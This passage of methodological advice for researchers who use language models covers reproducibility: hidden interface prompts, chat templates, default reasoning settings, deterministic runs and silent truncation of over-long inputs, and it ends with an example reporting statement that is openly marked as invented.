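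The chat windows of Nebula and Blablador add built-in prompts that researchers may not notice. Their APIs leave more of the prompt to the user, so researchers should use the API and save the instructions they send. Models also need a template, which arranges the researcher's text in the format used in training. Kimi K3's template is a small program, and the team should archive it with the tokenizer.

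The paper should report default settings. Kimi K3 always reasons, by default at maximum effort, which affects its answers and running time. Where exact repetition matters, the team can turn on the slower calculation mode that keeps other requests from affecting the answers, fix the random seed, and use the same type and number of GPUs.

Documents that exceed a model's input limit can lead to wrong answers without causing an error. In the Finnish study, one model with 70 billion weights got 92.6% of questions right on the shortest quarter of records and 6.2% on the longest quarter, because those records exceeded its limit. Researchers should log the length of every input and compare it with the model's limit before they trust the labels.

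For the political scientist, an adequate record might read as follows (the details are invented):

> We ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 in the developer's 8-bit version, downloaded from Hugging Face on 4 December 2026, on one rented H100 with 96 GB of memory. We used vLLM 0.19.0, temperature 0, seed 1 and a limit of 1,200 output tokens. No input exceeded 3,000 tokens. The weights, container, prompts, code and raw answers are on Zenodo. A second run on 2,000 articles gave the same label for 99.6% of them.

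With those files, another laboratory could rent the same kind of card for a day and repeat all 15 passes for roughly $80 to $165.
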